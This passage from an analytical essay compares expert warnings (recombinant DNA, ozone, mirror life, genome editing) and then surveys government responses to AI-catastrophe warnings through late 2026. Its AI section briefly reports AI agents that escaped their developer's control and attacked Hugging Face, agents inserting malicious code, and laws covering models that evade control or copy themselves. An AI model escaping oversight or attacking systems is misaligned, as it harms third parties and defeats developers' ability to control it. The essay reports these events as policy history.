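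This history is good evidence that the scientists had influence, but not that they prevented harm, since there may have been little harm to prevent. It doesn't show that they were wrong to be careful, because in 1974 they couldn't have known how the experiments would turn out, and caution caused only a short delay.

Their success owed a lot to who controlled the activity. The scientists who issued the warning also did the experiments, so they could carry out their main recommendation by holding off on their own work. They didn't have to persuade a government to restrain anyone else. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw support from researchers who broke the rules. Scientists were also used to taking guidance from its committees. Given these advantages, the moratorium might have held even if the explanation behind it had been vaguer.

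### The chemistry of ozone loss

Scientists worked out how people could damage the ozone layer before anyone had detected any damage. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recounts the two discoveries. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone proposed that chlorine in the upper atmosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. They thought there was very little free chlorine there, but the following year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a source, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

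Manufacturers disputed the theory. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, quotes a full-page newspaper advertisement from June 1975 in which DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. For the next ten years the company maintained that no such evidence existed.

The United States banned CFCs in spray cans and other inessential products before there were data showing that the atmosphere had changed. Under the Clean Air Act of 1977, regulators needed only a "reasonable expectation" of harm, and they based the ban on a chemical hypothesis and computer models of future ozone loss.

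Other governments moved more slowly. They agreed in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 to cooperate on research and monitoring, but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over one site in Antarctica was about 40% lower in early spring than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". American and Japanese satellites had missed it because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below the expected range.

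Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to limit eight chemicals and to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls that the evidence was still weak. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed it decreasing. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

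The evidence became much stronger within six months. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. It also concluded that CFCs and halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, had caused the Antarctic hole. Governments then repeatedly tightened the treaty, extending it from eight chemicals to more than 90. Industrialised countries phased out CFCs in 1996.

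### Haas and Litfin on the ozone treaty

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers with helping to bring about the ban. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from the United Nations and the US State Department. He found that the community's members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Sometimes they persuaded individuals, and sometimes they took over the channels through which officials made decisions. He thought their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the situation for every other government and company.

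According to a review by Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, Karen Litfin set out to apply and test Haas's theory in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) but found that the evidence didn't fit. Scientists had not fully agreed, and what they knew did not imply any particular policy. The same findings could support several interpretations, which suited different governments and companies. Policymakers also had to make their own economic assumptions, above all about how fast CFC use would grow.

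According to a note in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, modellers projected health effects 90% greater when they assumed that emissions would grow by 2.5% a year than when they assumed 1.2%. Chemists could not say which rate was more realistic, but over the hundred years that the models covered, emissions would roughly triple at 1.2% (1.012¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.3) and increase almost twelvefold at 2.5% (1.025¹⁰⁰ ≈ 11.8).

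In Litfin's account, the ozone debate changed in 1986, when people began to ask what decades of continued growth in CFC emissions would do. "Knowledge brokers", technically skilled officials in fairly junior posts, had much of the influence. They interpreted the science for negotiators and shaped it to suit political ends. The negotiators claimed not to be considering the Antarctic ozone hole, but it made some interpretations easier to accept than others.

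These accounts conflict less than they seem. Haas included policymakers in his community, and some of Litfin's brokers might well have qualified as members. They mainly disagree about whether scientists agreed first and then persuaded governments, or whether politics helped determine which scientific claims mattered. Litfin's evidence is a good reason to doubt a simple version of the first view. But Parson regards her book as mainly a critique, since it doesn't propose a specific alternative or systematically examine other explanations.

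Benedick sides mostly with Haas, calling international scientific consensus "essential". Having negotiated the treaty, he may be inclined to think it had a sound basis, but he also says the science was speculative when governments signed. Both can be true if scientists agreed more on the data and methods than on the forecast. About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment before the final negotiations, so delegates who disagreed about the future at least had the same findings.

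### A shared mechanism of uncertain size

When governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer before they had proof, the experts who favoured controls already agreed on much more than that a disaster was plausible. They accepted the mechanism by which chlorine destroys ozone, but were unsure how much ozone would disappear and how soon. The ozone case is therefore weaker support for acting on limited expert agreement than is sometimes assumed.

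The scientists who warned about CFCs were unsure of p and L in the threshold formula but fairly sure that cutting CFCs would make e positive. Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could be half as big as predicted or twice as big. Even if it were half as big, fewer CFCs would mean less damage. By contrast, experts who disagree about an AI measure often disagree about whether it would help at all.

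The mechanism that experts agreed on was also incomplete. The natural concentration of chlorine is about 0.6 parts per billion. Over several decades, the concentration above Antarctica more than tripled without visibly affecting ozone. When it passed two parts per billion, the ozone began to collapse each spring. Nobody had expected such a threshold, and the models behind the treaty had underestimated ozone loss.

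The treaty was still useful because it limited the supply of chlorine, which was a cause of the damage whether or not the models were right. Litfin noticed that after 1987 negotiators increasingly judged policies by how much chlorine they would leave in the atmosphere, partly because scientists agreed less about how that chlorine would affect ozone. Containment had worked similarly for recombinant DNA. In both cases, experts agreed on one step that the harm depended on and had a measure that acted on it.

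The history also bears on agreements that take effect only after an alarming event, such as the deal Sebenius's reasoning would allow between a worried AI expert and a sceptic. Ozone negotiators considered such agreements in the early 1980s. Parson notes that scientists needed ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide. A treaty that required this finding before any cuts would have had no effect until 1988, when chlorine was already well above the Antarctic threshold. Parson adds that a response chosen in advance may be wrong by the time it is needed. The Montreal negotiators instead began with moderate cuts and arranged for expert panels to review them regularly.

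### What else explains the ozone treaty

Scientific agreement can't explain the timing by itself. The mechanism was public from 1974, and American and European officials could read the same papers. The United States banned CFC spray cans in the 1970s, but the European Community was still the main opponent of strong controls in 1986. Benedick blames the Community's close ties to industry. During the negotiations, his team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer of CFCs.

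The ozone hole probably mattered a great deal. Grundmann argues that it convinced DuPont, which signalled in 1986 that it would no longer oppose international controls. Its 1975 promise then made further resistance awkward. Experts had previously spoken of a gradual thinning that might amount to 10% or 20% in a century, but now there was a coloured picture of a gap over a continent. The picture was persuasive partly because Rowland and others had spent a decade explaining how CFCs could cause such damage.

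Technology also helped make the ozone warnings effective, because a government can more easily ban a chemical if its makers expect to sell a replacement. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion lent itself to a technical solution more than many environmental problems do, which gave companies a central role. He accepts that regulation pushed them to innovate, but thinks the usual accounts neglect the power they had from controlling the technology.

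Negotiating tactics may also have mattered. In a study that Parson summarises, Szell argues that governments that wanted strong controls pressed for decisions when public concern was high, and that the measures stayed in force after concern faded. These governments could also open with extreme demands and still get a real cut when they compromised, since the most their opponents could ask for was the status quo.

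### Mirror life

The warning about mirror life concerned an organism that did not exist. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror-image form. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from such mirror-image molecules.

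In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that nobody should create one. They published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the warning. Their account of the danger has four main steps:

1. Immune systems identify and destroy microbes with molecules that fit the shapes of ordinary ones, so they might largely fail to respond to a mirror bacterium.
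2. Viruses that kill bacteria, and many other natural enemies, would also be unable to attack it.
3. It could grow on nutrients that have no handedness, or engineers could adapt it to use ordinary sugars.
4. It could therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with little prospect of anyone removing it.

No one has tested the whole sequence, and no one could do so safely. But specialists can check many of the steps separately, for example by measuring how well enzymes break down mirror proteins. The scientists recommended that nobody make mirror organisms or fund work to create them unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them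 down slowly.

Scientific bodies responded quickly. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted an international conference on the subject in June 2025, and researchers met again in Manchester that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Much of the debate has been about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell.

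It is too early to call the warning about mirror cells effective in the way the ozone warning was. A bioethics committee's recommendation is not binding, and researchers give up little by promising not to build something they can't build yet. The warning will be properly tested only if a mirror cell becomes feasible and someone has a reason to want one. Still, a small group of experts put an unfamiliar danger on the international agenda within a year by explaining it in detail instead of giving a probability.

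### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and they largely agreed on how such editing could cause harm. The editing tool can cut DNA in the wrong place, or change some of an embryo's cells and not others. Such an error could make the child ill, and later generations could inherit it.

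In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited eggs, sperm or embryos to produce children. Governments would voluntarily commit to allowing no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research could continue. After that period, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted others and established broad agreement in its own society. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, was one of the signatories.

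No global moratorium followed, even though the proposal seemed to share the earlier moratorium's advantages of a clear mechanism, a simple measure and eminent supporters. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter alongside Berg, opposed it as too rigid, although he had called He Jiankui's experiment irresponsible. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with edited embryos until the method was reliable, but it also described the conditions under which a country might begin. A World Health Organization committee recommended stronger oversight in 2021 without proposing a treaty. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year American companies were openly raising money to develop embryo editing.

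Few people seem to have tried to repeat He Jiankui's experiment, so the call for a moratorium may have had some effect. But existing laws, the technical difficulty and He's punishment could explain that restraint on their own. Dozens of countries already prohibited heritable genome editing before 2019, and China tightened its criminal law after a court sent He to prison.

Experts disagreed little about causes, so such disagreement can't be the main reason governments did not adopt the proposal. They were divided over values and the form of the rules. Some thought parents should eventually be able to edit the human germline to prevent serious inherited diseases, and others thought nobody should ever edit it. Some who agreed that clinical use was unacceptable for now preferred strict scientific criteria to a formal ban. In Haas's terms, the experts shared causal beliefs but not a common policy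 enterprise, and perhaps not values.

### What four cases can establish

The table compares the warnings. "Mechanism" means an account of how the harm would happen, even if nobody knew how large it would be.

| Warning | Serious harm plausible? | Mechanism agreed? | Measure that followed | Adopted? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, but size disputed | Partly: escape or infection, then unknown effects | Postpone some experiments, contain the rest | Yes, by the scientists, then the NIH | Scientists controlled the work; one main funder |
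| Ozone | Disputed at first, then widely | Mostly, but size unknown | Make fewer CFCs | Partly in the 1970s, widely from 1987 | Ozone hole, DuPont, substitutes |
| Mirror life | Widely among specialists | Largely, but untested | Don't create mirror organisms | Recommended, not yet binding | Nobody can make one yet |
| Genome editing | Yes | Yes | No pregnancies with edited embryos | No global moratorium; many national bans | Divided values; earlier laws |

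A few selected cases can refute a general claim. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Montreal Protocol refute the claim that experts must agree on the size of a danger before anyone will act. A shared mechanism is not always enough to get a measure adopted either, as shown by the genome editing proposal and by Europe's resistance to CFC controls for more than a decade after 1974.

The cases can't show that experts must agree on a mechanism for their warnings to be effective, because in every case they agreed on at least part of one. Testing that would require studying warnings from experts who agreed that a disaster was plausible but could not agree on any step leading to it. Recombinant DNA comes closest, but even there the experts agreed that containment would reduce the risk.

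That makes it doubtful that people who hold the thin consensus on AI can claim these successes as precedents. They would have a stronger case if they could identify a step that all their threat models share. Training very powerful AI systems is an obvious candidate, since every threat model seems to require such systems. But some experts fear that one country's restraint would make a race worse, whereas scientists at Asilomar didn't have to worry that stricter containment in one laboratory would make other laboratories more dangerous.

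Four cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. In the two clearest successes, experts agreed on the mechanism, but a powerful organisation (the NIH in one case and DuPont in the other) was also able to change what others did. Genome editing had no equivalent, and any well-equipped fertility clinic might attempt it. Control over the activity could therefore explain the outcomes about as well as agreement about causes does.

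These cases also can't show how often warnings succeed. People remember Asilomar and Montreal because they led to action, and including one disappointing case doesn't correct for all the warnings that nobody remembers. A fairer test would start from a list of warnings compiled when experts issued them, before anyone knew which would prove correct or which governments would heed. Being correct and being heeded don't always go together. Biologists won strict rules against a danger that turned out to be minimal. The first limits on CFCs were too weak for a danger that turned out to be worse than the models had predicted.

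## What governments have done with warnings of AI catastrophe

Governments have responded to warnings about AI with declarations, testing institutes, disclosure laws and voluntary agreements. No major government has yet made companies slow the development of their most powerful models. Officials usually give reasons for their decisions. Some cite a general risk of catastrophe, some a particular danger such as AI-enabled hacking, and some the need to stay ahead of China. These stated reasons are evidence of how much the agreement that AI catastrophe is plausible has influenced policy, although politicians may have other reasons they prefer not to mention.

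### Bletchley and the Biden order

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, came close to acting on the thin consensus alone. On 26 October 2023 he quoted the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in a speech and announced a government institute to test new models. But he also said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Roughly as Haas's theory would predict, the experts' warning helped persuade him to study the danger, and the poor understanding of AI gave him a reason to delay legislation.

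A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but accepted no binding duties. The summit also led to the series of scientific reports that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

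President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. He gave broad reasons for it, including fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests to the government. It described these as models that might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until officials found a better criterion, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

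Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new one to remove what he called barriers to American leadership in AI. American policy became more permissive because the president changed, not because experts had become less worried. Judging by AI Impacts' surveys, researchers were if anything becoming more worried.

The testing institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them, but under new names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), lawmakers are likely to ask how its mission has changed and whether recent staff changes have weakened it.

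### A veto and the laws that came after it

California's legislature passed a much stronger measure in 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who are about as eminent, opposed it, and Li warned that it would hurt universities and developers of open models.

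Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with its author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. A small model in a hospital or power grid, he argued, might be more dangerous than a large one that answers trivial questions. Economic interests may also have influenced him, since he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Famous researchers were on both sides, so he could have cited experts for either decision.

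Newsom then asked a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, to recommend a better approach. They favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which mostly covers these measures. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk by the ways a catastrophe could happen, including expert-level help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control. Lawmakers didn't have to decide which was most likely, because they could require companies to describe their precautions against all of them.

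New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are part of the same wave of state legislation. According to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), the White House asked Congress in 2026 to replace much of this state law with a national framework. Congress now seems unlikely to agree. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws will keep setting the standard for companies, because most Democratic proposals would set federal minimums that states may exceed.

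The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's preamble lists several, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

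The same passage mentions "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley signatories had used that phrase a few months before the EU adopted the Act, and European lawmakers credited it to "international approaches". This borrowing is unusually direct evidence that a general warning can end up in binding law. However, the EU had been working on the Act since 2021, mostly for other reasons, and would have passed some version of it anyway.

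### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order

Trump's administration mostly left AI companies alone until April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws not yet known to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to discuss Mythos and other matters. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, the model led officials to speed up AI security work they had already begun.

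On 2 June Trump signed an order on early government access to new AI models. Developers may submit a model for evaluation, and if its hacking abilities pass a threshold, they give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that agencies must develop a classified test to set the threshold. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, and MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* quotes the official reason for it, that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Officials did not cite extinction or the state of alignment research.

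The order became weaker as officials drafted it. An early version would have made government vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A draft from May set a 90-day review period. Trump was due to sign it that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had reportedly objected to him in person. Industry sources told CNN that many companies wanted a shorter review, and the major companies dealt directly with the White House on the text (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). The final version explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

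A voluntary review may also miss the models that most need it. The government can't compel a company to take part, and one that has neglected safety has less reason to volunteer than one that expects to pass or wants the government's goodwill.

In the same month, Trump directed the Pentagon to bring the newest models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January 2026, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon evidently accepts that alignment is imperfect, which is close to the second premise of the thin consensus, but it concludes that the United States should hurry because falling behind would be worse.

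### Calls to slow down after the Hugging Face attack

The next shock came in July, when OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was much closer to what people who fear loss of control had predicted than anything Mythos had done. Politicians reacted within weeks, but mainly by asking for information. A House subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Leading House Democrats later asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

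Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also referred to the attack in her annual address on 16 September. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) reports that she told the European Parliament that developers had been "ringing the alarm" since the incident, and that heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow work on AI that improves itself. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added. Few leaders have relied so openly on experts' worry, but she also gave more specific reasons. She predicted that new models would soon give Europe's adversaries unprecedented hacking abilities, and pointed to agents that had escaped or inserted malicious code.

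Von der Leyen's proposals were modest by comparison. She said she would invite the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down, and promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and giving early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) observes that her answer to the threat of hacking consisted of partnerships and a meeting.

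Europe would also give up less than the United States if AI slowed down, because most of the leading developers are American. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes von der Leyen as saying that Europe need not develop the most advanced AI to gain the most from it. A leader who believes this has less to lose by taking warnings seriously. Her speech is good evidence that developers' warnings reached the top of a government, but weaker evidence that they changed what that government wanted.

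In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal in early September. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and ban superintelligent systems. Sanders justified it mainly by citing the warnings, writing that the people building AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", as Common Dreams reported. A poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, found 68% in favour of the plan and 25% against, with 63% support among Republicans. But voters don't have to give up anything to back a pause in a poll, and many may have heard few arguments against it.

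William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House, made an even purer precautionary argument. He said that a 5% chance of an engineered plague, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI that wrecks the economy was too great a risk, and he called for a pause in AI development and data centre construction. He later won his seat, but he had campaigned mainly against local data centres.

Trump rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Other American officials and some executives argued that slowing down would help China. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump described this as the companies policing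 themselves. The accord's contents resemble measures that people with quite different fears about AI could support, but it has no legal force.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

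Most of these voters were probably not thinking of extinction. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but doubts that AI decided many people's votes. If Hashim is right, Congress may soon act on expert warnings because of an election decided largely by other issues.

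Several proposals for the new Congress address catastrophic risk. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the committee that handles most technology bills, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

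Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that using AI to build AI would make other dangers worse. Trahan's draft includes a provision on such automation that would turn this shared belief into a legal duty. The overlap doesn't show whether she got the idea from researchers, from the companies' own announcements or from the events of the summer.

Trump can veto any of these bills and would probably veto a strict one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Even united Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Overcoming a filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block most bills, takes 60 votes, so united Democrats would need 4 Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato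 Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat as a way to keep regulation light.

According to National Law Review, bipartisan measures have the best chance, such as those to protect children online and limit exports of AI chips to China. Neither is mainly a response to the agreement that AI catastrophe is plausible. Supporters of export controls usually want to keep the United States ahead in AI, while people who fear a race between states might worry that the controls will intensify it.

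### Whether officials who accept the risk change their priorities

Officials could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think other things matter more. The best evidence on this comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American national security specialists conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and their median length of service was ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

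The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or more. Only 26% saw a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe, which the survey defined as more than 10 million deaths caused by AI before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Apparently many thought people could lose control of some AI systems without a disaster on that scale.

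Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents chose a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% put the chance of losing control at 10% or more but did not lean toward safety, because 87% gave that estimate and 67% chose either balance or speed. This suggests that accepting the risk does not by itself lead officials to favour caution.

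The same comparison doesn't work for catastrophe. The 26% who gave it at least a 10% chance could all be among the 32% who favoured safety, so belief in a high risk of mass death might be strongly linked to caution. A single survey also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, since someone who chose "balanced" may have favoured speed a year earlier.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's report on its survey, announced that a majority of national security experts saw the risk of catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This result is weaker than it looks, because the majority is 61% of only the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit. That is about 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. Some of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, and only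 about 25 people, 45% of the 56, put it in a higher one. Of those asked about their limit, 24% were too unsure to name one.

The sample may also overrepresent people worried about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and participants' referrals, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already considered AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, supported the survey. On the other hand, the summer's incidents became public after the survey closed and may have made officials more worried.

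Respondents agreed much more about particular limits, and 96% thought that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI make launch decisions, though it left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Everyone understands how an accidental launch could cause a catastrophe, and the ban requires the armed forces to give up little.

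Several respondents complained in their written answers that the government had no procedure for turning an identified risk into a decision. A warning that AI might escape control includes no next step for any particular official. Mythos was different because the agencies responsible for cybersecurity already existed and knew how to find and repair software flaws.

### Three explanations

The table lists the main measures and proposals with the reasons that officials gave for them.

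| Measure | Main stated reason | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Possible catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | None binding |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Many harms; for the largest models, weapons, hacking and evasion of control | Had to report test results until 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophic harm | None, because of the veto |
| Trump's revocation, 2025 | American leadership in AI | Ended the duty to report |
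| SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophe by several named routes | Must publish plans and report incidents |
| EU enforcement powers, 2026 | Systemic risk by several named routes | Must reduce risks or face fines |
| Trump's June order, 2026 | National security, mainly hacking | May submit models for testing |
| White House accord, 2026 | Self-policing by companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Sanders and Casar's proposal, 2026 | Developers' warnings of a threat to humanity | None yet |

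One explanation is that general warnings put AI catastrophe on the agenda. Sunak's speech, the wording of the AI Act and von der Leyen's address all support this. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observed that the AI safety community's concerns had spread to officials in several countries, but that the 2023 call for a moratorium had not slowed AI development. When officials cited only a general danger, they mostly agreed to study it. The biggest exceptions, SB 1047 and the plan by Sanders and Casar, have not become law.

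General warnings of AI catastrophe do little to explain when American policy changed. It tightened in 2023, loosened in 2025 and tightened a little in 2026, while experts issued such warnings throughout.

Another explanation is that governments act when someone demonstrates a specific danger. The June order fits this well, more because of its content than its date. A model that finds thousands of security flaws could plausibly have led officials to write a test of hacking ability, but a general fear of AI would not have. However, SB 53 and the AI Act became law before Mythos existed, so lawmakers don't always wait for a demonstration. The Hugging Face attack also fits poorly. It was more alarming than Mythos in some ways, yet by the beginning of December it had led to inquiries, speeches and draft bills, but no binding federal rule. An incident seems to have more effect when officials already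 know a remedy.

The remaining explanation is that company interests and rivalry with China determine how far a measure can go. *Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a student thesis at the College of William & Mary, defends a version of this. It compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, and argues that the AI safety community had many features of an epistemic community but that competition between the two countries kept it from having lasting influence. In China, ideological conformity and national security took priority over the experts' concerns. If this is right, a fuller consensus might not have helped much.

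The history of the June order supports this explanation, since officials dropped compulsory vetting and cut the review from 90 days to 30 after companies objected and Trump raised the subject of China. But Kalish studied the two countries where rivalry is strongest, so the comparison can't show how the same experts would have fared without it. The EU is a partial test. It has less at stake in the race and, as the explanation predicts, the strictest law, but it also regulates many other products more strictly than the United States does. The expert community may also have lacked a shared account of causes, the most important of the features Haas describes, even though it had many of the others.

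Company interests and rivalry with China are also separate forces, and they sometimes conflict. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, Trump's administration agreed to let the company sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, so fear of China alone probably doesn't determine its policy. By September 2026, some heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace and Trump was refusing, so company interests can't fully explain his refusal either. The companies might accept a slowdown that also applied to their competitors, while still resisting a rule that delayed each release by 90 days.

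The record is consistent with the view that warnings raise the subject, demonstrations shape particular measures, and interests limit those measures. However, this account could fit almost any outcome, and the order of events can't confirm it. Officials signed the June order after Mythos appeared, but they had begun work on AI security earlier and might have signed something similar without Mythos. Mythos might also have had less effect if three years of general warnings had not prepared officials to take it seriously.

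The three supposed causes are also hard to separate because the same companies are behind all of them. Anthropic's leaders signed the 2023 statement, and the company built Mythos, announced what it could do, and then took part in discussions of the order that followed. A government that acted after this may have been responding to an expert warning, a demonstration or a powerful company, and would probably give the same official reasons in each case.
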